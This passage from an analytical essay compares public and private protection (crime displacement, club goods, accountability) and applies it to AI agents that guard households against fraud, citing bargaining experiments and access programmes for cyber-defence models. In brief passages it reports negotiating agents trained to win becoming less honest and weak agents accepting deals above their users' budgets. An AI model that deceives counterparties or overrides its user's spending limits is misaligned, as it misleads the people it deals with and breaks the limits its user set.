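Alternatively, baseline protection for everyone could stop half of the 200 attempts. Each user would face a 10 per cent risk, and there would be 100 victims.

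Complete displacement is an extreme assumption. Before anyone bought protection, 60 of the 200 attempts would have hit the 300 buyers. If a share *d* of those 60 moves to the other users and the attacker abandons the rest, the unprotected risk is

(140 + 60*d*) ÷ 700

The table includes the 18 per cent displacement from Mexico and a displacement of one half, slightly below the Italian estimate.

| Arrangement | Risk to an unprotected user | Victims in total |
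|---|---|---|
| No protection | 20% | 200 |
| 300 buy visible protection, all attempts move | 28.6% | 200 |
| 300 buy visible protection, half move | 24.3% | 170 |
| 300 buy visible protection, 18 per cent move | 21.5% | 151 |
| 300 buy hidden protection, attempts fall to 140 | 14% | 98 |
| Baseline stops half of attempts for everyone | 10% | 100 |

Visible protection with partial displacement reduces the number of victims but leaves unprotected users worse off. Hidden protection produces almost the same number of victims as the baseline, but all of them are among the 700 users who bought nothing, so those users would prefer the baseline.

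The result for hidden protection depends on the attacker making fewer attempts. If he kept making 200, there would be 140 victims, and the risk to unprotected people would stay at 20 per cent.

Buyers have a reason to prefer visible protection, though. If the product missed one attempt in ten, a buyer with hidden protection would face a 1.4 per cent risk, while a buyer with a visible sign would face almost none because the attacker would stay away. Without intervention, the market will therefore tend to produce stickers, badges and agents that announce their presence.

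### Total effort, the weakest member and the best effort

Some threats can't be moved from one person to another because they reach everyone or nobody. In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer described three ways separate efforts can combine to protect a group.

Safety may depend on total effort, as when neighbours contribute to a fund for street patrols. It may depend on the weakest member, as on an island where each landowner builds a stretch of sea wall and the water comes in over the lowest stretch. Or it may depend on the best single effort, as when several missile-defence batteries fire at one incoming missile and one hit is enough to stop it.

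If three neighbours put in 2, 5 and 8 units of effort, the group's safety is 15 when it depends on total effort, 2 when it depends on the weakest member and 8 when it depends on the best effort. One more unit from the first neighbour would raise safety in the first two cases but not the third. So the best place to add effort depends on which case the threat fits.

People pay too little for protection when it depends on everyone's total effort. Suppose a £10 contribution to the patrols is worth £1 to each of 100 households. It is worth £100 to the street, but no household would make it for its own benefit alone. A compulsory charge like the one in Los Angeles solves this if the people who set it know roughly what the patrols are worth.

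The island has a different problem. No landowner gains by building higher than the lowest wall, but all of them may be willing to match each other if they can afford to. If one can't, everyone else's wall is wasted, so it is in the richer landowners' own interest to pay for the missing stretch, whatever they think about fairness.

When everyone's safety depends on the single best defense, one well-funded defender may be enough, but everyone may wait for someone else to pay. If the best defender might fail, backups still help as long as they don't share the weakness that makes it fail.

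Letting people buy their own protection is enough when the buyer bears the whole loss and the attack can't easily move or spread. A household that pays for backup copies of its photographs gets nearly all of the benefit and doesn't put anyone else at greater risk. People buy too little protection when most of the benefit goes to others, as with LoJack. Private purchase can't be relied on at all when a single unprotected or hostile actor could harm everyone, because even a customer with excellent protection would still depend on people who had bought no protection.

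### Protecting targets or stopping attackers

Threats from a single actor are also the hardest case for Buterin's argument that we should protect potential victims instead of pursuing attackers. He was answering the idea that some technologies are so dangerous that only a dominant power watching everyone could prevent a disaster. He objected that this can't work in a world of rival powers.

Kokotajlo doesn't think armour is enough against superintelligence. In his view, the strongest AIs at any time have to be aligned. The world might get by with some weaker AIs that aren't, presumably because the strongest ones could contain them.

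Buterin and Kokotajlo came closer to agreement on biological attacks. In *AI 2027*, AI transforms the physical economy within a few years. Buterin argued that if the strongest AI could turn forests and fields into factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest could install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings. Kokotajlo agreed that a rival company with an aligned AI could foil any particular attack if it prepared carefully, but he expected power to be so concentrated by then that no such rival would exist. He would be more optimistic if several companies were within three months of each other, although he thought aligning an AI would set a company back by more than that.

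Kokotajlo would rather have governments jointly regulate the development of advanced AI. He said this would create a single dominant power only in the sense that the UN Security Council is one, and he thought it could work even if attackers generally had the advantage. Noah Weinberger, a politics student, replied that the Council's five permanent members can veto anything that threatens them, so a binding treaty is unlikely unless the Council changes.

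The car studies suggest that the choice between one guardian and private protection is less stark than the comparison with sheep and wolves implies. An owner buys LoJack for one car, but most of the benefit comes from helping the police catch thieves. Private protection that also identifies the attacker can therefore protect other people without anyone having to monitor everyone. It still requires someone with the power to make an arrest, and it works only after an attack. Waiting for an attack is acceptable when the loss is a stolen car, but not when the first attack could kill millions of people.

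### Scams, shared warnings, software and pathogens

An AI agent that answers the phone in an obviously synthetic voice is visible protection. The fraudster hangs up and tries someone else, probably someone who couldn't afford an agent. A public filter that covers every household doesn't shift fraud from one household to another within a country, although fraudsters may switch to other countries or other kinds of fraud.

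Attackers may also try more often, because AI makes extra attempts easy. If the attacker in the worked example made 400 attempts instead of 200 in response to a filter that stops half of them, the risk would return to 20 per cent. The filter would have to stop three-quarters of them to keep the risk at 10 per cent.

A fraudster loses almost nothing when a phone call fails, so a hidden agent would have an effect like LoJack's only if it made failure more damaging. It could play along until the caller named a bank account for the payment, then report the account to the bank. If 3 per cent of households had such an agent, a fraudster who gave the same account to 50 households would have a 78 per cent chance of giving it to at least one of them. The approach assumes that the agents recognise the fraud and the bank freezes the account quickly. Fraudsters would respond by changing accounts more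 often, but that takes time and money.

Shared warnings about suspicious accounts and phone numbers have the same incentive problem as LoJack. One household's report can protect millions of others, but the household gains little from sending it and may give up some privacy. Agents could share reports by default, with personal details removed. Banks could also reward customers who take part. Massachusetts does something similar for car theft by requiring insurers to give a discount of at least 25 per cent to drivers with both an anti-theft device and a recovery system such as LoJack.

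Burglar alarms show what can go wrong when reports are easy to make. According to Cook and MacDonald, American police responded to 36 million false alarms in 2000 at a public cost of $1.8 billion, or about $50 each. Over 94 per cent of all alarms were false. AI agents could send mistaken reports much faster, and a criminal could send false ones to get an honest business blocked.

The operator could wait for several independent reports before blocking a number, but this would slow the response. If 3 per cent of households report scam calls, a fraudster can make about 33 calls on average before the first report and about 100 before the third. It might be better to delay payments after one report and block the account only after three.

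Software patches combine two of Hirshleifer's cases. Writing a patch depends on the best effort, because one good fix can be copied to every computer with the same flaw. Installing it inside an organisation depends more on the weakest member, because an attacker who gets into one computer can often reach others. If each of an office's 200 computers has a 99 per cent chance of being up to date, there is only about a 13 per cent chance that all of them are.

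A patch can also make people who don't install it less safe. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, even if the supplier hasn't disclosed it, and AI can speed this up. Automatic updates reduce the danger by protecting most people at about the same time, but a faulty update could then disable many computers at once. Suppliers can limit that risk by updating a small group first, but this gives attackers a little longer to exploit everyone else.

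Privately bought protection is weakest against engineered pathogens. Suppose 49 of the 50 companies that make DNA to order check for dangerous sequences. An attacker who knows this will go to the fiftieth, and the resulting disease can infect the other companies' customers as easily as anyone else. Improving the checks at the best company would achieve nothing. A rule covering all 50 would help much more, though it would need to reach companies in every country and people who can make DNA themselves.

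Once an outbreak has started, the other two cases matter more. Developing a vaccine depends largely on the single best effort, since one effective design can protect everyone if factories can make enough of it. Slowing the spread depends on total effort. Private protection helps other people here, because someone who doesn't catch the disease can't pass it on.

Suppose each infected person would infect three others without protection. If a third of the population bought complete protection, each case would still infect two people and the outbreak would grow. If public air filters instead halved transmission for everyone, each case would infect 1.5 people and the outbreak would grow more slowly. With both, each case would infect one person and the outbreak would stop growing. Any further protection would make it shrink. But the filters would have to be in place before the attack, and they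 would do little against a disease that spread through food or insects.

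## Unequal protection

Private protection can make a country safer on average and still leave some people much less safe than others. Some households can't get supplementary protection at all. Some bear more of the remaining risk once other people have bought protection. The public baseline may also decline if people who buy their own protection stop supporting it. Fixing one of these problems may not help with the others. For example, giving everyone a free AI agent would solve the problem of access, but if rich people bought better agents, fraudsters could concentrate on the free ones.

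### Who gets into the club

When security is a club good, there must be some way to determine who belongs to the club. In a gated estate, membership depends mostly on who can afford a house. *Policing and security as 'club goods'* (Crawford, 2009) starts from the view that governments no longer decide alone what security people need, or provide it alone. The chapter's subtitle raises the question of whether security clubs are "new enclosures", apparently comparing them to the fencing of land that villagers had once shared.

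Even cheap protection can be unequal. Neighbourhood Watch, in which residents keep an eye on each other's homes, costs almost nothing to join. But in *Angst Essen Seele auf…but it keeps away the burglars!*, Hope and Trickett used the British Crime Survey and the census to show a strong class bias both in which areas had a scheme and in which households took part. A free AI agent could have the same problem if people had to hear about it, apply for it and set it up. Built-in protection, like the burglary-proof doors in new Dutch homes, avoids this problem.

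Clubs aren't always for the rich, though. *Gated communities as club goods* describes two communities that used gates to deal with crime and other local problems instead of leaving for a safer district. The paper argues that planners who believe in local democracy shouldn't dismiss these residents as isolationists. A gate costs less than moving house. Similarly, a housing association could buy one AI protection service for all its tenants.

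### Who bears the remaining risk

Visible protection can push crime towards people without it, but the gap in victimisation between protected and unprotected people can widen even without this displacement. Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky (2010), in *Crime Distribution and Victim Behavior during a Crime Wave*, studied the sharp rise in crime in Argentina in the late 1990s. The increase in victimisation was almost 50 per cent larger for poor people than for rich people. Home robberies rose significantly more for the poor, while street robberies rose by similar amounts for both groups.

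The difference between homes and streets suggests that private protection was part of the reason. Rich people could hire guards for their homes, but on the street they could do little except take the same precautions as poorer people, such as avoiding dark places. The gap would also have widened if guards had simply prevented robberies in rich homes, so the pattern doesn't show that they diverted robbers to poorer ones.

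Whether a fall in crime is fair can also depend on how one measures it. Suppose burglary risk falls from 10 to 6 per cent in a poor district and from 4 to 2 per cent in a rich one. Risk has fallen more in the poor district, by four percentage points against two, but it has risen from 2.5 times the rich district's risk to three times.

Equal risk doesn't mean equal harm either. A £4,000 fraud takes 80 per cent of the savings of someone with £5,000 and less than 1 per cent of the savings of someone with £500,000. If a public fraud filter gave both people the same protection, a fraud that got through would still cause the poorer one far more hardship. If the aim is to prevent hardship, there is a case for giving poorer households better protection than richer ones, though markets tend to do the opposite.

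### Whether buyers stop supporting the baseline

People who pay for their own guards may not want to pay for police as well. Suppose a town votes on extra police patrols that would cost each household £100 a year and halve its risk of burglary, and that a burglary costs £4,000. A household with a 6 per cent risk would save £120 a year on average, which is more than it would pay for the patrols. A neighbour whose guard has already cut the risk to 2 per cent would save only £40, and so has a reason to vote against them. If enough households have guards, the others go without patrols that would have been worth the money to them.

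This result depends on the guard substituting for the police. A guard who can only watch and phone for help might cut the risk to 5 per cent when the police are far away and to 1 per cent when the extra patrols are nearby. The patrols would save that household £160, so it has more reason to vote for them than a neighbour with no guard. LoJack works this way, as the guards in Oakland were supposed to.

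There is little direct evidence on whether buying private security changes people's support for public police. The Hampstead residents who tried to crowdfund extra officers clearly hadn't given up on the police. Voters in New Orleans's French Quarter refused to renew a tax for extra public safety, but the result doesn't show whether those who voted against it had private security. British guard and police numbers both grew in the early 2020s, which would be surprising if private security had badly damaged support for the police, although fear of crime could have increased both.

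The fall in arrests in the Los Angeles business districts may have left the police more time for other neighbourhoods, or given the city a reason to spend less on policing. A better test would track households' views on police funding before and after they bought security, and compare any changes with those in similar households that bought none.

People who buy private agents could also keep paying taxes for the guardian but stop complaining when it fails. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the parents who care most about quality are often the first to move their children to private schools, so public schools lose the people most likely to demand improvements.

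AI agents could make this worse by hiding the failures. When the old man's agent stops a caller with a cloned voice, he may not realise that the public filter let the call through, so he has no reason to complain about the filter. Meanwhile, a neighbour with no agent loses money to the same caller. If agents automatically reported such calls, the filter's operator could publish how many frauds it missed that private agents caught. Voters would then know how much less protection the public filter gave than a paid agent.

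### Availability, quality and quantity

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) describes three dimensions along which people's access to AI agents differs: availability, quality and quantity. Availability is whether someone can use an agent at all, which depends on laws, infrastructure, price, language and digital skills. Quality includes how well the agent reasons, how fast and reliable it is, which tools it can use and how it tends to behave. Quantity is how many agents someone can run at once.

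They argue that AI agents differ from earlier technologies in two ways. Running many agents is more like directing a workforce than owning a better tool, and agents compete directly with each other. A shop's better sales agent can cost its customers money, whereas a household's better washing machine doesn't leave the neighbours worse off.

The number of agents matters most when one side can keep trying. An insurer with a thousand agents could contest every claim, while each customer has only one agent to argue back. But Sharp and colleagues cite evidence that the benefit of adding agents can drop steeply when the agents are very similar, because they keep producing the same answers. They also point out that people with few alternatives are likely to depend more on their agents, so a service failure would hurt them more.

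A capable agent is no use if banks and websites refuse to deal with it. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) describe how online platforms block agents with technical barriers, terms of service and lawsuits. They see the beginnings of a rule in a case between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity: an agent needs the platform's permission as well as its user's. Under such a rule, a bank could admit its own expensive agent and shut out a cheap independent one. They propose instead that people entitled to use a service should normally be able to send an authenticated agent, and that platforms should restrict agents only to prevent specific harms.

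Existing law does little about any of this. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the European Union's AI Act addresses access to AI's benefits mainly through non-binding provisions. For example, it encourages companies to design systems that people with limited digital skills can use, but largely lets companies decide whether to do so.

### When a stronger agent meets a weaker one

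Much of the evidence on what users lose by having a weaker agent comes from bargaining. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated AI agents haggling over real electronic devices, vehicles and homes, with no human customers. They gave both agents the retail price, the buyer's agent its user's budget, and the seller's agent an estimate of the wholesale cost.

Nine models played both roles. To measure the cost of a mismatch, the researchers treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as weak ones. They compared 39 purchases that all the pairings completed.

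| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount | Payment compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | Same |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2.1% more |
| Qwen-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1.1% more |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen-14B | 11.3% | 6.9% less |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14.1% less |

A weak agent cost sellers much more than buyers. Zhu and colleagues describe the sellers' losses as lower earnings, but their figures measure the drop in sale price, and profits would fall by a larger percentage. If a dealer pays $16,000 for a car that would normally sell for $20,000, a 14 per cent lower price cuts the profit from $4,000 to $1,200. Small traders and people selling their own belongings may therefore be most at risk from weak agents.

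Weak agents also exceeded their users' budgets. The smaller Qwen model accepted deals above budget 11.8 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, and the problem was worst when budgets were low. When budgets were large, some agents told the seller how much they could spend and ended up paying more than the retail price. Poor households are more likely to suffer from an agent that overspends, and rich ones from an agent that bargains poorly.

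These models are now old, but *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) found that exploitative bargaining patterns persisted as models became more capable. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also ran an experiment with newer models, real people and real goods. For *Project Deal* (2026), it recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then negotiated for a week without consulting them.

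The company ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. The employees exchanged goods according to the 186 deals made in one of the Opus-only markets, which were worth just over $4,000 in total.

People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the average price was about $20. Both differences were statistically significant. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

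The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals at 4.06 and Opus's at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That split could easily happen by chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a preference. The participants were volunteers from one company, which sells both models and so has some interest in showing that the better one is worth having.

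An agent's bargaining skill also depends on its instructions. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write a strategy for an AI agent that would negotiate the price of a used Toyota Camry. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could get a similar car for $22,000, so they had $4,000 to divide. Each person wrote instructions for both roles and could test them as often as they liked. The stakes were small, since winning the whole $4,000 in both roles would have earned a person a bonus of only $4.

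*Agentic Interactions* (2026) reports that results varied at least as much between agents as they did when people negotiated for themselves. Users' personal characteristics explained about 17 per cent of the variation in the agents' results, and better models made little difference. The paper calls the ability to make an agent do what one wants "machine fluency" and suggests that it could become a new source of inequality.

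Project Deal seems to contradict this, because people who told their agents to bargain aggressively did no better than the others. One possible reason is that Claude interviewed the participants and their answers were turned into instructions for the agents, whereas Imas and colleagues had people write their own. If so, a public agent should interview its users and work out the strategy itself, because a blank text box would favour people who already know how to use it.

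A more expensive model doesn't always get a better deal. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Alibaba's best model was very capable, but as a seller it kept only 27 per cent of the gains against the other companies' best models. The researchers' instructions about how patient to be affected the results far more than the choice of model. Changing those instructions is free, but a user has to know that they matter.

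In 19.2 per cent of negotiations, the weakest group of models accepted a contract that lost money for one side. The middle group did so in 0.6 per cent and the best group in none. This is the most useful finding for a minimum standard, and it shows that a mid-priced model avoided nearly all of these mistakes. Liang and Xu suggest that weaker models need an automatic check on whether a deal is profitable, which should cost much less than replacing the model.

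Making every agent tougher could also do harm. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), researchers trained a small Qwen model to get better deals, and it became a stronger but less honest negotiator. When they trained the buyer and seller together, the results favoured the seller, and the two sides were worse off overall than with untrained agents. A government that subsidised the toughest agents for everyone might therefore pay for an arms race that leaves people worse off overall.

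All these experiments measure how two sides share the gains from a deal, not fraud, where the victim gains nothing and may lose everything. But they suggest that people can't reliably judge an agent by how satisfied they feel, and this is probably also true of agents that protect people from fraud. Someone whose agent misses a fraud will notice the missing money, but not that a better agent would have stopped it.

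### Who gets the strongest cyber-defence models

AI companies sometimes decide who gets the best protection by choosing who can use a model. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. They included partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It also offered up to $100 million in free usage.

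OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which started two months earlier, is closer to a licence. Security workers who verify their identity can get fuller use of the company's models for defensive work, and businesses can apply on behalf of their teams. This lets in more people than a list of partners, but a village school with no security staff is unlikely to apply.

Both companies have a good reason for these restrictions. A model that finds flaws for people who want to fix them can also find them for people who want to exploit them. Giving everyone immediate access would be formally equal, but it could hurt the people who are slowest to repair their systems. Giving defenders a head start might protect those people better, even though they never use the model themselves.

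When an AI model finds software flaws, who is protected depends on who receives the repairs. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, an automatic update can protect a pensioner as well as a bank. But if a bank uses the same model to fix its private systems, those repairs don't help its competitors. A hospital that runs old, custom software may not benefit in either case. The companies involved could reduce this gap by giving priority to widely used software and by paying someone to check systems whose owners have no security team. Because users remain exposed until a flaw is fixed, the companies could also publish how many of the flaws they found have been repaired for ordinary users.

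Unequal access between countries is harder to address. Both companies are American, and the US government could press them to favour its allies if it considered these models strategically important. Sharp and colleagues warn that countries might sell weaker versions of their agents abroad. A hospital in an excluded country would then have to rely on shared software updates or a less capable model, while its attackers might have stolen access to a better one.

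### Whether falling prices will close the gap

Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, expects much of this inequality to be temporary. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines that everyone will have an AI agent that can negotiate with other people's agents over issues like noise, traffic and pollution. Legal work that costs $10,000 today might cost pennies, and he points out that a billionaire's phone is no more powerful than anyone else's.

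The phone is a good comparison for protective tasks with a fixed difficulty. Once a phone can show a map or make a clear call, a more expensive one adds little. Similarly, calling a daughter's own number before sending her money takes the same work however convincing the original caller is, so falling prices should eventually bring that check to everyone.

Other protection depends on being better than the attacker. Suppose an agent's chance of recognising a fraud is

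D ÷ (D + A)

where D is the computing power defending the household and A is the computing power the attacker uses against it. If a poor household spends £10, a rich one spends £90 and the attacker spends £30 on each, the poor household stops 25 per cent of frauds and the rich one stops 75 per cent. If computing then becomes ten times cheaper and everyone spends the same amount as before, D and A both grow tenfold. The percentages don't change at all.

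Real fraud is somewhere between these two cases, and the bargaining experiments give evidence for both. Falling prices would have helped people avoid the loss-making contracts, because a mid-range model avoided almost all of them. But the gap between Opus and Haiku was between two models available at the same time. Haiku's successor may be as good as Opus 4.5, but by then other people will have Opus's successor.

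The billionaire can also employ people to answer his phone, and with AI he could run hundreds of agents that check each other's work. Falling prices would let a poorer household run more agents too, but not as many. How much this gap matters depends on how quickly extra agents stop adding protection, which probably varies with the kind of attack.

A public baseline should therefore rely as much as possible on checks that don't require outsmarting anyone, such as payment delays, calls to known numbers and confirmation of the account holder's name. These won't catch everything, since a patient fraudster can persuade a victim to confirm the payment the next day. But with them in place, a household's safety would depend less often on having a better AI than the attacker.

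### Public agents, vouchers, credits and standards

Krier accepts that some people will need help until prices fall. He suggests that governments or charities could provide basic agents, much as public defenders represent people who can't afford a lawyer. He also proposes vouchers, like those that pay for schooling in Sweden, and an allowance of computing power that people could use as they liked. Sharp and colleagues discuss a similar idea, universal basic agency, under which justice requires that every citizen have access to a good enough agent.

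A public agent is the simplest remedy for people who wouldn't otherwise have an agent. The government could enrol them automatically and test one product thoroughly. But giving all the poorest households the same agent would expose them to a common-mode failure. Sharp and colleagues also warn that a single provider could lock users in and weaken competition. And some people won't want a government agent to read their messages, particularly if they have reason to fear the government.

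Vouchers let people choose among several suppliers, so one weakness is less likely to affect everyone. But choice works well only if people can tell a good agent from a bad one, and Project Deal suggests that they often can't. Suppliers could then compete on friendliness and advertising while spending less on protection. A voucher scheme needs an independent body to test the agents and remove the bad ones from the scheme.

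An allowance of computing power gives people more freedom and avoids having officials decide which uses are essential. But an agent needs more than computing power to be useful. A person with a large allowance still needs access to their bank, a well-designed agent and some idea of what to ask it. They might also use up the allowance on things they enjoy more than fraud protection and have none left when a fraudster calls.

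Krier would give more generous vouchers for healthcare, education and democratic decisions than for disputes over garage parking. That makes sense for negotiation, but protection is harder to divide by subject because fraudsters choose the subject. A message about a parking fine can begin an attempt to empty someone's bank account, so a protective agent needs to cover trivial messages as well as important ones.

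A promise of "an agent for everyone" doesn't mean much unless it specifies which agent, because the cost depends mostly on how good the agent is. The United Kingdom has about 28 million households. Giving the poorest fifth of them a voucher worth £5 a month would cost about £336 million a year, which a government could easily afford. Giving them the kind of guardian angel that Branwen expects to cost more than $1,000 a month would cost over $67 billion a year, which a government could hardly afford.

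In the example with £10 and £90 households, a £20 voucher would raise the poor household's chance of stopping a fraud from 25 to 50 per cent, while the rich household's chance would stay at 75 per cent. If the attacker then doubled his spending to £60, the poor household's chance would fall to 33 per cent, even with the voucher. A voucher that looked generous one year could be inadequate the next, so a government would have to keep adjusting it as attackers changed their spending.

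A minimum standard addresses unequal protection more directly because it can set a level of performance instead of an amount of money. It could require an agent to obey its user's spending limit, delay unusual payments and stop a certain share of realistic attacks. The first two requirements are cheap, and separate software can enforce them without relying on the model. The third is harder because suppliers might design their agents to pass the test, so testers would have to keep inventing new attacks.

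A standard can also make protection less equal if it is the only measure. If the requirements add £10 a month to the price of the cheapest agent, some households will go without. The standard would probably work best with a voucher large enough to buy at least one approved agent, and with approved agents running on several models. Testers could try each agent with users who had written no instructions, since those users would depend most on the default settings. They would also need to repeat the tests when stronger attack tools appeared, and suppliers should have to replace any agent that no longer passed, without waiting for its users to notice.

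## Who answers when a protector does harm

An AI agent that protects one household can harm people outside it. Suppose the old man's agent mistakes a plumber's invoice for fraud and reports the plumber's bank account. Agents in other households act on the warning, the bank freezes the account, and the plumber can't pay his two employees that week. The old man has lost nothing and may never hear about it. The plumber buys nothing from the old man or the agent's supplier, so he can't punish either of them by taking his business elsewhere.

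### Five parts of accountability

Lister and Jones (2016), in *Plural Policing and the Challenge of Democratic Accountability*, start from the common view that people with power should have to justify how they use it, before a forum that can impose a sanction. In the plumber's case, that requires five things:

- a known actor, so that he can find out whose agent reported him
- a record of what the agent saw and did
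- a duty to explain, which falls on some person or company
- a body that can judge the explanation, such as a court or a regulator
- a sanction or remedy, such as a fine, compensation or an unfrozen account

If nobody has to explain the harm, accept a penalty or pay compensation, there is an accountability gap.

All five have to work in the same case. If each works 80 per cent of the time and they fail independently, all five will work for only about 33 per cent of victims. Even if four of them always worked, one victim in five would still get nothing.

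| Part | Public police | Private guards | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known actor | An officer of a known force | A uniform and sometimes a licence | Often nobody, until someone traces the agent |
| Record | Official files, some open to the public | Company files, usually closed | Detailed logs, if someone keeps them |
| Duty to explain | To senior officers, politicians and courts | Mainly to the client | Unsettled |
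| Body that can judge | Courts and complaints bodies | Courts and licensing authorities | Courts, with few precedents |
| Sanction or remedy | Discipline, dismissal, damages | Loss of job, contract or licence, damages | Damages from a person or company, or withdrawal of the agent |

### Guards and the US Constitution

In the United States, a victim's rights depend partly on who employs the officer or guard who harmed them. The constitutional rules on searches and arrests bind the government, and they apply to a private guard only if a court decides that the guard is a "state actor". Sklansky (1999), in *The Private Police*, says this is rare. Other guards work under a "hodgepodge" of private contracts, state and local regulations, and the ordinary law of assault, trespass and false imprisonment.

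Suppose a police officer searches a shopper's bag without good reason and finds drugs. The judge may exclude the drugs from the trial, and the shopper may be able to sue under federal civil rights law. If a store guard makes the same search on the store's behalf, the prosecutor can usually use the drugs as evidence. The shopper's only remedy is probably to sue the guard or the store under state law, which few people facing a drug charge will do.

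Sklansky thinks it is a mistake to make too much of security companies' frequent claim that their guards have only the powers of ordinary citizens. States and cities give many guards full or partial police powers. Most states also let shops briefly hold suspected thieves in ways that would otherwise be unlawful. Courts have to decide how much official power makes a guard a state actor, and Sklansky concludes that some of their answers will inevitably be arbitrary.

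*The Paradox of Private Policing* (Joh, 2004) describes the security force at Walt Disney World in Florida, whose 800 members patrolled the grounds, answered emergency calls and investigated crimes up to the point of arrest. In one case, two of its officers looked and behaved like police, but the court decided they weren't "real" police. Twenty years later, in a case that involved a high-speed chase, the parents of Rob Sipkema sued for the force's operations manual under Florida's public records law. A state court again treated the officers as private. The parents therefore couldn't get a record, the second part of accountability, which the law would have required a police department to release.

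People often can't tell which rules apply to the person stopping them. In a later chapter, also titled *The Paradox of Private Policing* (2019), Joh describes public and private police as increasingly hard to tell apart by function, responsibility or appearance.

### What a licence can enforce

Britain has tried to close part of the gap with licences. The Private Security Industry Act 2001 created the Security Industry Authority, which licenses contract guards, door staff, bodyguards and some other security workers. Applicants must have training and pass a criminal records check. It is an offence to work without a licence or to employ someone who doesn't have one. The authority can revoke a licence if its holder breaks the conditions or gets a relevant conviction.

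Licensing makes guards easier to identify and lets the regulator bar a guard from the job by revoking the licence. It does much less to make anyone explain a decision. If a shopping centre tells its guards to remove groups of teenagers who have done nothing wrong, guards who carry out the order politely can keep their licences.

The licence also doesn't cover many of the people who give the orders. Lister and Jones report criticism that the system leaves out in-house guards and companies that install security systems. Security companies have a separate, voluntary approval scheme, which one critic regards as ineffective self-regulation. When Lister and Jones wrote, the government planned to license companies instead and make them responsible for checking their own staff, but the authority was still licensing individuals in 2026.

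A licence for a protective AI agent would have to cover the supplier, because one decision by the supplier can change how every copy behaves. Revoking it would also do much more damage than revoking a guard's licence, because a million households could lose their agent overnight, whereas another guard can take over a shift. The regulator would therefore need smaller sanctions that it could use without hesitating, such as suspending an agent's power to report bank accounts while leaving it free to screen phone calls.

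### Dismissed officers in Florida

There is little evidence on how guards answer for harm in practice. The Vera Institute of Justice's *The Public Accountability of Private Police* used case studies from New York, Johannesburg and Mexico City because its authors found the existing literature "remarkably uninformed by empirical data". Case studies can identify the checks that operate in each city, but measuring how often guards harm people, and how many victims get any redress, would require a count of incidents that security companies have little reason to publish.

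Grunwald, Rappaport and Berg (2024), in *Private security and public police*, measured whether dismissal keeps police officers out of security work. They linked the records of everyone who held a Florida security licence between January 2016 and July 2021, nearly 300,000 people, to the state's police employment records.

Only about 2 per cent of the Florida guards had worked as police, contrary to the popular idea that private security is full of former officers. But police departments had fired roughly a quarter of these former officers, about 1,500 people, or one guard in 200. The Marshall Project (2024), a news organisation that covers criminal justice, puts the share at about 30 per cent when it also counts those who had faced serious complaints.

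Movement in the other direction was rarer still, with about 1 per cent of guards becoming Florida police officers within five years. Among people who failed the state's entrance test for police work, 16 per cent found a job in private security soon afterwards. Ten per cent of guards had an arrest on their record before they were hired, compared with 1 per cent of police, though an arrest doesn't mean they had done anything wrong.

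Dismissal also did not always keep officers out of the police. Of the officers whom Florida departments fired, 13 per cent found another police job and 11 per cent found work in private security. An officer fired for violence may therefore go on to work in either field.

The study doesn't show that the fired officers harmed anyone as guards. Earlier research by Grunwald and Rappaport found that fired officers who got new police jobs were more likely than others to face discipline or dismissal again. That is a reason for concern, but the research didn't measure how guards behave. Grunwald and colleagues also note that their data leave out unarmed guards whom a business employs directly, police officers who moonlight as guards with their department's permission, and sworn officers at private universities. A Florida shop can avoid the licensing system by employing unarmed guards directly, much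 as a British one can.

### Police who don't answer either

The rehired officers are one sign that public police can escape accountability too. American officers can often invoke qualified immunity, which blocks many lawsuits for damages unless the officer violated a clearly established right. Sklansky argues in *Private police and democracy* that reformers in the 1950s and 1960s protected police departments from political interference so successfully that the departments often seem accountable to no one. Moving work to private guards might then seem to reduce accountability very little. Some people even praise private policing as more accountable, because a dissatisfied client can hire another company.

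Sklansky asks to whom guards are accountable, and for what. He thinks that even the most independent police department gets more public supervision than almost any security company. Police departments also at least accept that their job is to protect everyone in the area, whereas a guard at a jewellery shop has no such duty to people outside the shop.

In *The Private Role in Public Safety*, Heydari (2022) argues that whether a protector is public or private is a poor guide to the harm it might do. Public agencies, like private ones, can be secretive, hard to sue and swayed by money. For example, donors can pay for police surveillance equipment with very little public oversight. Private groups sometimes do better, so Heydari wants public and private groups that do similar work to follow similar rules.

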